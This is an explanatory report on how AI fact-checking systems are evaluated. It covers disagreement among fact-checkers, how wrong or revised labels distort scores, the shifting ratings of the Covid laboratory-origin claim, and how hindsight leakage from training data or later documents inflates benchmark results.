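Whole articles are probably harder to rate consistently than single claims. An article can contain a true headline, a misleading comparison and a wrong date, and each checker must decide how much these matter. Political articles are even harder to rate consistently. When the checkers scored accuracy on a finer scale, their scores correlated at 0.56 on the 109 political articles and 0.69 on the other 98. After a trial round of 20 articles, Allen and colleagues discussed the larger disagreements with the checkers and found that they had reasons for them, so carelessness does not seem to be the cause.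 Four journalists who later rated the same 207 articles agreed with one another only slightly better, with an average correlation of 0.67.

Fact-checkers still disagree when they judge single claims as simply true or false. Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *NewsBench*, had specialists with fact-checking experience judge about 300 claims taken from AI systems' answers to questions about the news. The specialists knew the date of each answer, so that they could judge it by what was known then, and were told to reserve "false" for clear contradictions. Their agreement was only 0.39 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure related to kappa. Experts in the same project agreed more when they sorted sources by type (0.83) and, surprisingly, when they decided whether an answer was politically neutral (0.72).

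The specialists agreed more often than an alpha of 0.39 might suggest. Wilde and colleagues chose the claims so that 20% were unsupported. If the specialists also called about 20% false, they would have agreed on 68% of claims by chance and actually agreed on about 80%. Wilde and colleagues concluded from the specialists' written reasons that most disagreements were about how strictly to apply the standard. One claim was that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy problem, and experts could differ over what counts as "most", as the two checkers in Verrow differed over "ignored".

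Experts may disagree even when they have the same evidence. In *Decide less, communicate more* (2025), five experts each judged the same five medical claims from the same research abstracts. Agreement stayed low even after the researchers revised the task several times in response to the experts' comments. The researchers acknowledge that five claims are too few to generalise from, but the result fits the larger studies. Better search tools would help with disagreements like the one over DMX, but not with the one over Carson's "anyone".

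### What wrong labels do to a score

Suppose that every claim is either true or false, that a system's verdicts are right with probability *a*, and that a fraction *e* of the reference labels is wrong. Suppose also that labels are equally likely to be wrong for true and false claims, and that the system's mistakes have nothing to do with the labellers'. The system then matches the label in two situations. Either both are right, which happens with probability *a*(1 − *e*), or both are wrong, which happens with probability (1 − *a*)*e*. With only two possible answers, two wrong answers are the same answer. So:

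measured accuracy = *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*

With 10% of the labels wrong, a system that is right 95% of the time scores 85.5% + 0.5% = 86%. One that is right 90% of the time scores 82%, and a perfect one scores 90%. Label error also multiplies every difference between systems by 1 − 2*e*, where *e* is the share of wrong labels, so a real difference of five points shrinks to four here. An evaluator who knows *e* can recover the true accuracy by computing (measured accuracy − *e*) / (1 − 2*e*). With more than two labels the loss is usually greater, because a wrong verdict may not match a wrong label.

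A 10% error rate is realistic for a fact-checker. Two checkers who are each independently wrong on 10% of claims will agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of them, close to the 80% estimated for the specialists in *NewsBench*. In *CommunityFact* (2026), a dataset whose labels come from Community Notes, the labels matched independent judgments of the facts in 90.3% of the examples the builders audited. Some mismatches may be the auditors' mistakes. Others arose where a claim depended on a contested legal or historical framing, so neither side was plainly wrong. The formula does not cover those cases, because it assumes that every claim has a right answer.

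The assumption that AI systems and labellers make mistakes independently is harder to defend. On 5 March a fact-checker rated the depot claim false because of the spokesman's statement. An AI system that read the same statement would also have rated it false, and an evaluation using the site's label would have marked that verdict correct. Systems and labellers often rely on the same early reports, and a system trained on fact-checkers' archives can learn both their good and bad habits.

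If *s* is the share of all claims on which the system and the label are both wrong, measured accuracy is *a* − *e* + 2*s*. It exceeds the true accuracy whenever *s* is more than half of *e*, in other words when the system repeats more than half of the labellers' mistakes. For a system that is right 90% of the time, with 10% of the labels wrong, the results are:

| Share of wrong labels that the system repeats | Measured accuracy |
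|---|---|
| 10% (independent mistakes) | 82% |
| 50% | 90% |
| 80% | 96% |
| 100% | 100% |

Shared mistakes can therefore put a worse system above a better one. The system in the third row scores 96%, ten points more than a system that is right 95% of the time but makes its mistakes independently.

Developers who audit their results tend to find only the label errors that lowered their scores. Wilde and colleagues built an AI judge to apply their experts' standard, and a senior fact-checker reviewed over 200 claims that the judge had called false and the experts true. In 60% of these cases, the judge was right or the claim was seriously ambiguous. For example, the experts had accepted a claim that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained. Like the audit of InFact's errors, this review covered only disagreements, so it could not find mistakes that the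 judge and the experts shared.

### Majority, discussion or the full spread

The most common way to combine several ratings of one claim is to take the majority. For *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) needed labels for news articles within two or three days of publication, before fact-checking sites were likely to have covered them. They sent each article to six professional fact-checkers from leading national outlets, who could answer "true", "false or misleading" or "could not determine", and used the most common answer as the label.

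Taking a majority vote among fact-checkers reduces the errors they make independently, but not the errors they share. If three checkers each misjudge 10% of true-or-false claims, and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on only 2.8%. Altuncu and colleagues object that a simple majority also treats all fact-checkers as equally competent, unbiased and thorough. A vote can also fail to produce a winner. Six checkers can split three to three, and Allen and colleagues' three checkers all chose different categories for 18 of the 207 articles. Still, a vote among several fact-checkers is better than treating one fact-checker's ratings as the truth, a common practice that Allen and colleagues warn against.

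Another method is to have the checkers talk until they agree. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) reports that at RMIT ABC Fact Check in Australia, three experts work on a check and the whole team decides the verdict. Wilde and colleagues used a variant in which a senior expert settled the disputed labels. Unlike a vote, discussion can let the one person who found the decisive document persuade the other two, but it can also let the most senior or most stubborn person win. When the checkers disagree about how strict to be, the agreed label reflects whose standard prevailed, and later users of the dataset cannot tell there was a dispute.

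The third option is to keep all the ratings. Markowitz and colleagues, who are researchers and not professional checkers, checked ten statements and agreed on eight. On each of the other two, three of them said "false", while the fourth believed the statement was false but thought the evidence too ambiguous for that rating. A majority vote would label both statements "false", and a discussion might have led to either rating. Recording "three false, one uncertain" keeps the fourth rater's doubt and lets an evaluator score a system's verdict against the spread of ratings instead of a single answer.

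Keeping each fact-checker's rating also shows where a system fails. Allen and colleagues asked groups of 26 laypeople, balanced by political party, to rate articles from the headline, opening lines and publisher alone. The groups matched the professionals' majority label on 82.6% of the articles on which the professionals were unanimous and 74.2% of the rest. A single average would have hidden this difference and would have depended on the share of contested articles in the test.

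Collecting several ratings for every claim is expensive, and three or four give only a rough idea of how a larger group would divide. A split is also hard to interpret from the numbers alone, because the evidence may be thin, the checkers may differ in strictness or one of them may have made a mistake. For the same reason, an evaluator should not read "three out of four said false" as a 75% chance that the claim is false. If ten fact-checkers had rated the depot claim on 5 March, all ten would probably have relied on the fire service's statement and called the claim false. A vote, a discussion and a full record of the ratings would all have produced the same confident but mistaken label.

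## When a published label changes

The fact-checking site changed its label on the depot claim twice, and anyone who had copied the label before a change had a rating the site no longer used. Whether an evaluator should adopt the new label depends on why the site changed it. The site may be correcting a label that was wrong from the start or updating one that was right as of its date.

### Why labels change

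Sometimes the checker made a mistake, as the specialists in *NewsBench* did when they accepted the claim about "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme. Nothing had happened in Iran to change the answer. A label corrected for this reason should replace the old one everywhere, including when marking verdicts that systems gave before the correction, because the evidence was already available.

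A label that changes because of new evidence calls for different treatment. Snopes's "unproven" rating of the rumour about DMX's vaccination was reasonable on 9 April 2021 but out of date three days later, when PolitiFact rated the rumour false. Someone who had copied only the Snopes rating would then have held an outdated label, but a system that answered "unproven" on 9 April did nothing wrong.

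The world can also change after a correct rating. Snopes gives the rating "Outdated" to items whose original rating no longer matters because of later events, such as the repeal of a controversial law. One such item is a November 2017 alert about a missing 15-year-old girl. An alert like that can be true when it is posted and wrong a week later, while people are still sharing it. *Staying Up to Date with Fact and Reason Checking*, a book chapter on old news that keeps circulating, argues that even claims that were accurate when first published therefore need to be checked again as time passes.

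An evaluator can solve this by putting a date in the claim. Whether "the girl is missing" is true depends on when someone asks, but the truth of "the girl was missing on 29 November 2017" does not change. When a claim has no date, the label "Outdated" means neither true nor false, so counting every label except "True" as a refutation would misclassify a genuine alert as false.

A label can change even when the world and the evidence have not. LIAR, a dataset of PolitiFact statements, uses "barely true" for the rating PolitiFact now calls "mostly false". A program comparing the dataset with the site would count a revision for every statement with that rating. Someone reducing the ratings to two classes might also group "barely true" with the true statements and "mostly false" with the false ones. A label can also change because a fact-checker interprets the claim differently. If PolitiFact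 had adopted Snopes's interpretation of Ben Carson's use of "anyone", it might have moved from "mostly false" to "mostly true" without learning anything new about what Carson wrote.

A checker can also withdraw a rating without replacing it. PolitiFact did this with a claim about the origin of Covid-19.

### The laboratory-origin claim

On 15 September 2020 the virologist Li-Meng Yan told the Fox News host Tucker Carlson that the virus behind Covid-19 was "a man-made virus created in the lab". Yan also accused the Chinese government of releasing it intentionally. The next day PolitiFact gave the claim that the virus was man-made its lowest rating, "Pants on Fire". Funke (2020), in *Tucker Carlson guest airs debunked conspiracy theory*, argued that scientists around the world had shared the virus's genetic makeup and that its structure ruled out manipulation. Facebook labelled the clip of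 the interview as false information.

The experts Funke quoted differed in how sure they were, and PolitiFact followed the most confident of them in its ruling. A group of biologists had written in March 2020 that their analyses "clearly show" the virus was not a laboratory construct. A spokeswoman for the World Health Organization (WHO) called an animal origin "probable, likely", and Anthony Fauci, then director of the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, said the evidence was "very, very strongly leaning" against deliberate manipulation.

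The ruling was also narrower than the public argument about laboratories. Funke noted that the evidence did not rule out the accidental escape of a virus under study. Engineering a virus, letting one escape and releasing one on purpose are three different things. A natural virus can escape from a laboratory, so evidence of a leak would not be enough to show that Yan was right.

Accounts differ on when Facebook banned the claim that Covid-19 was man-made. *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (Lu and Setiawan, 2026), citing *The Guardian*, states that the company was removing such posts in April 2020 and allowed them back on 27 May 2021. In its own dated log, *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed* (Rosen, 2020), Facebook announced on 8 February 2021 that it would begin removing claims that Covid-19 was "man-made or manufactured", and on 26 May 2021 that it would stop. An Associated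 Press story from the time of the reversal, *Facebook Won't Remove Posts Claiming COVID-19 is Human-Made* (WTTW News), also puts the ban in February.

The company's log is the better evidence, and its layout may explain the confusion. Rosen published the page on 16 April 2020, then added each new announcement above the original text. Facebook's policy that April was to remove only misinformation that could lead to imminent physical harm, such as the claim that drinking bleach cures the virus. When fact-checkers rated other posts false, Facebook attached a warning to those posts and showed them to fewer people. Facebook banned the claim that the virus was man-made for 107 days, but it had been putting warnings on posts that made the claim since at least September 2020.

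PolitiFact withdrew its check on 17 May 2021, nine days before Facebook lifted the ban. In a note above the article, the editors said that their sources had included researchers who asserted that the virus could not have been manipulated, and that this assertion was "now more widely disputed". They removed the check from PolitiFact's database pending a fuller review, and described the claim they had checked as "unsupported by evidence and in dispute". Rosen attributed Facebook's change to the "ongoing investigations" into the virus's origin and advice from public health experts.

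Neither organisation said that the virus was man-made. In effect, the label changed from "false" to "unverified", and a system that answered "true" in September 2020 would be wrong under either label.

It is harder to say whether the first rating was a mistake. In their note, the editors mentioned a change in how widely experts accepted an argument, but no new finding about the virus. PolitiFact's policy is to rule on the information available at the time, so later disagreement would not by itself make an old ruling wrong. But the September article already contained grounds for a milder rating, since two of its main authorities had spoken of likelihood rather than certainty. A rating of "Unsupported by evidence" would have been defensible on both dates.

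Official bodies still disagree about the virus's origin. In June 2025, a WHO advisory group of 27 experts reported that the weight of the available evidence suggested the virus had spread to people from animals, either directly from bats or through another species (WHO, 2025). WHO's director-general kept all hypotheses open, including a laboratory leak, because China had not supplied the early genetic sequences, details of animals sold in Wuhan's markets or information about Wuhan's laboratories that WHO had requested. In early 2026, 23 of the 27 experts repeated in *Nature* that most peer-reviewed evidence favours an animal origin and that certainty would require more data. The University of Nebraska Medical Center's *COVID's origins* reproduces the opening of their article.

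Some US agencies instead favour a laboratory origin for COVID. Klepper (2025), in *CIA now believes COVID most likely originated from a lab*, reported that the CIA thought a laboratory origin more likely but had "low confidence" in this conclusion and still considered both origins plausible. The agency had only reanalysed its existing intelligence, so an assessment can also change because someone weighs the same evidence differently. The Energy Department had reached a similar view two years earlier, also with low confidence, and the FBI's director had called a lab leak "most likely".

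The Trump administration has gone further than the agencies' cautious assessments. The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) presents a leak as the true origin. In June 2026 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, described research on bat coronaviruses in Wuhan as "now widely viewed as the source of the unintentional lab leak" (*Press Releases 2026*, 2026). U.S. Right to Know, a campaigning nonprofit, judged in *Newly declassified 2020 intelligence assessment found Wuhan lab's conditions were ripe* that the press release went beyond what the documents released with it appear to show.

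Virologists who study the origins of pandemics are much less divided than the intelligence agencies and see strong evidence for an animal origin, as Michigan Public's *Animal spillover?* (2026) reported in July. "Widely viewed" therefore does not describe their opinion. Two studies in *Science* in 2022 found that the earliest known cases clustered around a market in Wuhan, and the researchers argue that an outbreak starting at the laboratory would have spread from there. Supporters of the leak theory answer that the analyses rely on incomplete data from the Chinese government and that nobody has found an infected animal at the market.

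An evaluator who takes labels from official sources could therefore mark "the virus leaked from a laboratory" as true on the White House's authority or as unresolved on WHO's. The best label in 2026 for Yan's claim that the virus was man-made is still "unverified", though most of the published science points against the claim. Lu and Setiawan use this case to show that what people can know about a claim may change even when the claim doesn't. They worry that a model tested on it today might just recall "how the story ended", but the virus's origin is still unresolved.

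### How organisations record changes

PolitiFact's withdrawal is easy to trace because the editors dated their note, gave a reason and kept the original article underneath. Many fact-checkers have promised to be open about corrections. In *The commitments of the Code of Principles*, the International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN), a standards body for the profession, requires its signatories to publish a corrections policy and "follow it scrupulously". One signatory, the West African organisation Dubawa, promises in its *Corrections Policy* to clarify, correct or update a story when new evidence significantly changes it, and to explain what prompted the change and why and when it was made. An evaluator needs much the same information, but in machine-readable form.

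Snopes's "Outdated" rating is less helpful for this purpose. It means that later events have superseded an item, but readers can't tell from the rating alone whether the item had been true or false. A dataset that stores only the current rating loses the earlier one.

There is no good estimate of how often fact-checkers change their ratings. Researchers have little evidence on how correction policies work in practice. Counting correction notices would not give the rate, because a notice may fix a name or a date without changing the rating. A site with few corrections may also be unusually careful, or it may seldom recheck its published articles.

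Community Notes also lack a well-established rate. A note can disappear from a post because later raters find it less helpful than earlier ones did, without anyone having found a mistake in it. Even an exact count of the notes that disappeared would therefore differ from the number of wrong notes by an unknown amount.

Dataset builders can estimate what share of their own labels have changed by revisiting a random sample of the fact-checks they copied. If none of 300 has changed, the share for the whole dataset is probably below 1%. If the true share were 1%, the chance of finding no changes among 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

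### How an old label can reverse a ranking

Correcting a published label does not automatically correct the labels on copies of the same claim. Rosen reported that Facebook displayed warnings on about 40 million posts in March 2020, based on around 4,000 fact-checking articles, because its software looked for duplicates of stories that fact-checkers had debunked. Each article therefore led to warnings on an average of about 10,000 posts, and if a fact-checker changes a rating, Facebook has to find all of those posts again.

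Datasets spread old labels in a similar way, since developers download them, train on them and publish scores against them. Correcting the master copy does not change what a model has already learned from the old label. New copies can also be wrong. PolitiFact's archived article on Yan still ends with "We rate it Pants on Fire!", so a program that collects ratings from article text could pick up the withdrawn rating unless it also read the editors' note.

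A small number of old labels can decide which of two systems looks better. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 claims labelled true or false. System A matches 850 of the labels and system B matches 840. Fact-checkers then reverse 20 labels, and it happens that A had matched all 20 of the old ones and B none. A drops to 830 and B rises to 860, although neither system has changed a single answer. If the fact-checkers had instead withdrawn the 20 labels and the evaluator had left those claims out, B would still have overtaken A, but by less:

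| Treatment of the 20 labels | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Old labels kept | 850 of 1,000 (85.0%) | 840 of 1,000 (84.0%) |
| Labels withdrawn and claims left out | 830 of 980 (84.7%) | 840 of 980 (85.7%) |
| Labels reversed | 830 of 1,000 (83.0%) | 860 of 1,000 (86.0%) |

When a label is either true or false, reversing it changes the gap between two systems only if they gave different answers. One system then loses a point and the other gains one, so the gap moves by two. A's 10-point lead would disappear after five reversals that all went against it, and B would be ahead after six. Six reversals are 0.6% of the dataset, too small a share for a sample of 300 to rule out.

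The example is a worst case, because every reversal hurts A. If the 20 reversals were unrelated to the systems' answers, A would on average have matched 17 of the 20 old labels and B 16.8. After the revision, A would have about 836 matches and B about 826, so A's lead would barely shrink.

On breaking news, however, label revisions are unlikely to be so neutral, because systems and fact-checkers often rely on the same early reports. A system whose verdict contradicts those reports will score worse until the label changes.

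Even so, the new ranking is not always right. If the fact-checkers had made 20 mistakes, B was better all along. If new evidence caused the reversals, A may have followed the evidence available at the time more faithfully, while B's verdicts turned out to be true more often. An evaluator who sees only the labels cannot tell which of these happened.

### Keeping every version of a label

The remedy is to add each new label to the record without deleting the old one. Each entry needs the date the label applies to, the date on which someone issued it, its source and the reason for it. The fact-checking site is the source of all three labels for the depot claim, and the other details would look like this:

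| Label | Applies from | Issued | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | 5 March | 5 March | Spokesman said the fire began at the diesel pumps |
| Unverified | 12 March | 20 March | Fire service withdrew the statement |
| True | 14 November | 14 November | Investigator traced the fire to a battery cell |

The record needs both dates because the site's label lagged behind the evidence in March. Someone reproducing a score from 15 March needs the label that was public that day, "false", but someone asking what the evidence supported that day needs "unverified", because the fire service had withdrawn its statement three days earlier. With only the date of issue, an evaluator would penalise a system that took the withdrawal into account before the site did.

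Later users can decide from the recorded reason for a change whether to rescore old verdicts. A checker's mistake is a reason to rescore them, but a renamed rating only requires converting the old name to the new one. If the checker withdraws the label, the evaluator must choose whether to leave the claim out or treat it as unverified, and should publish that choice with the score.

Every score should be published with the version of the labels used to compute it. For example, a report might state that system A scored 85.0% on version 1 and 83.0% on version 2. If it gave only "85%", readers couldn't tell after a revision which labels the score was based on. To rescore systems, developers have to keep each system's answer to each claim as well as its total score. Forecasting platforms need similar records when they re-resolve a question, which means changing an outcome they have already declared.

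A fixed version lets people compare systems on the same labels, but it does not make those labels right. If everyone uses version 1, system A keeps its undeserved advantage wherever a label is wrong. Moving to version 2 removes only the mistakes people have found, and fact-checkers have more reason to revisit a famous claim about a pandemic than a councillor's remark about bus chargers. An old label may have survived because it is right or because nobody has rechecked it. Recording the date of each label's last review, even when the reviewer changed nothing, would let users tell which labels someone has rechecked.

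## Keeping later knowledge out of the test

Suppose a developer tests a new model on the depot claim a year after the fire, and the model answers "true". Its training data may have mentioned the failed battery cell, or its search tool may have found the investigator's report. Either would be hindsight leakage, meaning that information from after claim time has reached the system. Leakage makes a score on old claims a poor guide to how the system would judge a claim about a new fire. Better labels do not solve the problem, because even a carefully dated label does not show what information the system had when it answered.

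The two channels need separate remedies because a developer can block a search tool from retrieving a document but cannot easily remove a fact from a trained model.

### Evidence that contains the verdict

Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022), in *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*, called evidence "leaked" if it contains information that existed only after someone had verified the claim. One of their examples is the claim that half a million sharks could be killed to make a Covid vaccine. Until fact-checkers checked the claim, no reliable source had a reason to write that vaccine makers would not kill the sharks. The fact-checkers' article then became the evidence against the claim, and a system that finds the article can repeat its conclusion without checking anything.

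Glockner and colleagues looked for such leaks in MultiFC, a dataset that pairs claims from fact-checking sites with Google results. They took 16,244 false or misleading claims and searched the evidence for the addresses of fact-checking sites and for phrases that revealed a verdict. They found at least one of these for 69.7% of the claims. They also checked samples by hand and found leaked evidence for 97 of 100 flagged claims and 32 of 100 unflagged ones. Together, these figures imply that about 77% of the claims had leaked evidence.

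Glockner and colleagues trained BERT, an early language model from Google, to predict PolitiFact's ratings from the search results alone, without seeing the claim. It was right for 59.2% of the test claims with detected leaks and 23.0% of the others. Since BERT could not check a claim it had not seen, it must have learned to pick up the verdict from the search results.

### What the model remembers

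Lu and Setiawan looked for the other channel by asking Qwen3-14B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to judge AVeriTeC claims with no evidence at all. They then replaced the names, places and dates in each claim with placeholders and asked again. Their idea was that a model relying on a remembered outcome needs the names to find it. The results, converted here into approximate numbers of claims, were:

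| Claims | Number | Right with names | Right without names |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 819 | 345 (42.1%) | 107 (13.1%) |
| False | 1,735 | 1,468 (84.6%) | 1,626 (93.7%) |
| All | 2,554 | 1,813 (71.0%) | 1,733 (67.8%) |

Without names, the model largely stopped recognising true claims and answered "false" about 92% of the time. Overall accuracy fell by only 3.2 points because, although it judged 238 fewer true claims correctly, it judged 158 more false ones correctly. Always answering "false" would have scored 67.9%, since about two-thirds of the claims are false.

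Removing names also makes a claim harder to judge for reasons unrelated to memory. To estimate this effect, Lu and Setiawan repeated the test with GPT-2-XL, an OpenAI model whose training text ends in December 2017. That is before 97.5% of the claims, so it could not have memorised those outcomes. The share of true claims it recognised as true (its recall) rose from 39.4% to 68.6% when the names were removed. Lu and Setiawan conclude that losing information does not by itself make a model more likely to answer "false", and that most of Qwen's fall comes from remembered outcomes.

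The control, GPT-2-XL, is too weak to support "most". It was right on 60.6% of the claims with their names intact, worse than always answering "false", so it had little knowledge to lose. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show how a weak control can raise leakage estimates for forecasting models. They first compared several models with GPT-5, a control chosen to match how their main model's scores changed with the dates of the questions, and found no significant leakage in any of them. When they replaced GPT-5 with the much weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, the leakage estimate for their main model rose.

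A better sign of memory is that Qwen's confidence fell about three times as much on true claims as on false ones. Phi-4, a Microsoft model, followed the same pattern, while GPT-2-XL's confidence shifted almost equally on both. But names also help a model draw on legitimate knowledge. Qwen accepted with certainty the claim that Kanye West was running for president in 2020, then rejected it with certainty once the names were masked. West's candidacy was public during the campaign, so a model can know about it without knowing anything from after the claim. Masking also turned the claim that Russia had developed a vaccine against Covid-19 into a claim that a country had developed a vaccine to fight a person, because the software took "COVID-19" for someone's name. A careful reader might reject that too. The experiment shows that Qwen depends heavily on names and that an average can hide this,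 but it doesn't show how much of the dependence is hindsight.

Even a faint memory of the outcome can distort a score. Suppose a forecaster who doesn't know the outcome gives the depot claim a 40% chance of being true. The claim turns out true, so the Brier score is 0.6², or 0.36. If a half-remembered news story moves the forecast halfway to certainty, to 70%, the score falls by three-quarters, to 0.3², or 0.09. In general, moving the forecast a fraction *w* of the way towards the outcome reduces the error by a fraction *w*(2 − *w*).

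To measure the effect, Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of one model on text that differed only in whether news-style documents stated the outcomes of forecasting questions. One document stating the outcome of each question improved the Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 improved it by 0.063. With 64 documents, the gain was 0.010 on the easiest fifth of questions and 0.128 on the hardest fifth. Leakage therefore helps most on surprising outcomes, such as a battery fire that the fire service had first blamed on diesel.

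Telling a model to use only what was known before a given date does not work well. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) found this when it tested nine models on 470 resolved questions from Metaculus. Lu and Setiawan instead tried to remove the later knowledge from inside the system. They trained a small classifier on Qwen's internal activations, then measured how much the classifier's internal state helped predict a written account of what had happened, beyond what the evidence alone could predict. Penalising the classifier for carrying such information mostly lowered its accuracy. Reducing its state from eight numbers to two worked better, cutting the leakage measure from 0.168 to 0.046 while macro-F1 fell from 0.607 to 0.577.

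Some leakage remained in every setting, though part of it may not be hindsight. Negations or other wording that could hint at the verdict appeared in 41% of the written accounts, and a classifier has to represent its own verdict somewhere.

### Documents from after the claim

For the second channel, Lu and Setiawan gave Qwen3-14B up to five pieces of AVeriTeC's evidence on each claim. In one condition they allowed only point-in-time evidence, which here means documents published by the claim date. In the other they allowed everything in the dataset. Accuracy was 78.2% with point-in-time evidence and 84.4% with everything, compared with 75.3% for the model with no evidence. The gap of 6.3 points (before rounding) combines two different situations:

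| Claims | Number | Point-in-time evidence | All evidence | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No early evidence that could be dated | 1,361 | 74.6% | 83.5% | 9.0 |
| Some early evidence | 1,152 | 82.4% | 85.5% | 3.1 |

In the first row, the model had either some evidence or none. If the missing documents came later, the 9.0 points are a benefit of hindsight. If they were undated early pages, a checker could have read them at the time, and the test withheld them unfairly. Lu and Setiawan had also removed every claim labelled "not enough evidence", so the model had to answer true or false even when it had no evidence.

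The second row is a cleaner comparison, since the model had evidence both times. Lu and Setiawan treat its 3.1-point gap as an upper bound on strict hindsight, because their filter also removed early pages that they could not date. This holds only if the dates they did find are right. A page published in January and updated in June would count as January evidence, and its later content would help the model in both conditions, so the gap would not include that help. They did not check a sample of the dates by hand.

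Dating the evidence was the hardest part of the experiment. AVeriTeC links to an archived copy of each source, but the copy's date only shows when somebody saved the page. A copy saved before the claim proves that the page already existed, but a page saved later may also be older than the claim. Lu and Setiawan found a publication date on the page or in its address for 40% of the evidence. They had only the archive date for another 40%, and no date for 19%. The filter removed 68% of the evidence that the model would otherwise have seen, but only 7.7% had a reliable date after the claim, so the age of most of the "later" evidence is unknown.

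AVeriTeC's annotators used a search tool set to exclude pages published after the claim, but 18.8% of the documents with reliable dates were published after it.

On QuanTemp++, the dataset of claims about quantities, the gap between the two conditions was only 0.05 points. This small gap does not show that later evidence is harmless, because V and colleagues had already limited their searches to pages dated before each claim. As a result, 91% of the evidence also passed Lu and Setiawan's filter, and for 70% of the claims the model saw identical documents in both conditions. The comparison also cannot detect hindsight in the searches themselves, which a language model wrote from the finished fact-checks. In V and colleagues' example, the claim is that India's prime minister broke election rules by holding a rally, and one of the searches is about the "silence period" before voting, the rule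 that decided the verdict.

A system can also appear unaffected by later documents because it ignores its evidence. The small classifier that Lu and Setiawan trained on AVeriTeC gained nothing from the later documents, but it did slightly better with no documents.

### Why newer claims are not enough

Testing a model on claims made after its training ended seems to solve the memory problem. Chen and colleagues tried this in 2024 with GPT-4o and Google's Gemini Pro, both trained on text up to the end of 2023. They asked the models to rate the plausibility of 9,244 claims from the fact-checking archive of PolitiFact and 3,212 from that of Snopes without searching, and measured how well the ratings separated true claims from false ones.

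GPT-4o was nearly perfect on old Snopes claims but did worse on claims from around and after its knowledge cutoff, which is the pattern memorisation would produce. Adding Google results restored its performance, possibly because the search found the published fact-checks, a risk that Chen and colleagues raise.

On PolitiFact, by contrast, the models did better on more recent claims, and their accuracy was still rising in 2024, after their training had ended. Memory cannot explain this, so Chen and colleagues looked for an explanation in the claims themselves. They trained RoBERTa, a much smaller model with less factual knowledge, and it also did better on recent years. Neither hiding the speaker and date nor paraphrasing the claims changed the trend. The models rated true claims about equally plausible across the years but rated recent false claims less plausible than older ones. After reading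 examples, Chen and colleagues concluded that recent false claims were more sensational, so a model could reject them with common sense and no knowledge of the facts.

A model can therefore do well on new PolitiFact claims without remembering or checking anything. An evaluator who switches to newer claims may also be switching to easier ones. The depot claim, which sounds ordinary and is true, would be a harder test than a sensational false claim from the same week.

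A falling score after the cutoff is ambiguous too. Zhang and Stadie tested five leading models only on forecasting questions resolved at least 30 days after their training cutoffs, so the models could not have memorised any outcome. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older half of the questions. Models have more background knowledge of the period shortly before their cutoff, and this legitimate knowledge becomes outdated. Zhang and Stadie proved that evaluators cannot separate this effect from leakage using scores alone, however many questions they add. The decline on Snopes may therefore reflect a lack of both memorised verdicts and current background knowledge.

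### Verification or lookup

In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models to choose one of PolitiFact's six ratings or answer that there was not enough information. Standard models working from memory had macro-F1 scores of about 0.1 to 0.3. The researchers then gave each model summaries of PolitiFact articles, picked from a database by their similarity to the claim. Macro-F1 rose by 233% on average, one of the largest improvements in the field, and the best configuration reached 0.90.

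Each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict. The database also contained the summary of the article about the claim under test, and when the model received six summaries per claim, the right one was among them 98% of the time. The model only had to recognise it and copy the rating. DeVerna and colleagues conclude that a lack of good information holds models back, rather than how they reason over it. Their experiment cannot show this because the models never had the evidence without the verdict, so it measured how well they could look up the answer.

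Web search had the same effect to a lesser degree. GPT-4o with search scored 0.50 higher in macro-F1 than GPT-4o without it, and 46% of its answers linked to PolitiFact's own article on the claim.

Shukla, Dutta and Bhattacharyya (2025), in *Recon, Answer, Verify*, came closer to separating evidence from verdict. They took PolitiFact's articles on 2,982 claims and deleted by hand every sentence that gave or hinted at the ruling, about 18% of the text. The macro-F1 of three small models then fell by 22% on average. Even the lower scores overstate the models' ability, because a journalist had already found the relevant facts. One post, for example, claimed that a photograph showed a crash in Indiana. The edited evidence still includes the fact that a named photographer took it in Texas a year earlier, and finding that out was most of the work of checking the claim.

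Lookup is useful when an old rumour returns, and a platform that can match a post to a sound fact-check should do so. But at 8:15 on 4 March no database contained anything about the Verrow depot. On 6 March a database would have contained the site's mistaken rating of "false", and a lookup system would have repeated it until the site changed it on 20 March. DeVerna and colleagues did not test breaking news, and they warn that performance there may be worse.

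Whether later documents spoil a test depends on the test's purpose. *RAEGNet* (2026), which describes a fake-news detector, treats facts published after a news item as legitimate evidence for checking it, and removes only text that reveals the verdict. That suits a tool for historians or for cleaning up an archive, but not a test of what a system would have told a reader at 8:15. In that test, the investigator's report is a leak even if it never mentions the post.

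### How the defences compare

Evaluators have five main ways to keep later knowledge out, and most of them block only one channel:

| Defence | Outcomes memorised in training | Documents from after claim time |
|---|---|---|
| Date filter on a live search | Not blocked | Partly blocked |
| Excluding fact-checking sites | Not blocked | Blocks many published verdicts but not later news |
| Frozen document collection | Not blocked | Blocked if the dates are right |
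| Claims newer than the model | Blocked | Not blocked |
| Verdicts recorded before the outcome | Blocked | Blocked |

Date filters are popular because they require only a search engine setting. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested them on about 390 resolved Metaculus questions by searching Google and DuckDuckGo for pages from before each question opened. A language model then judged whether the pages contained later information. On Google, 71% of the questions had at least one page with a major leak, and 41% had a page that gave the answer outright. On DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%.

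The leaks arose in several ways. A database of missile tests, first published in 2017, had entries up to 2023. An article from 2016 contained no later information itself, but a box of related stories beside it mentioned a missile launch in December 2023. One page was marked as last updated in 2020 but described Finland joining NATO in 2023. A timeline of conflict between the US and Iran that ran to 2025 revealed an answer by listing no war.

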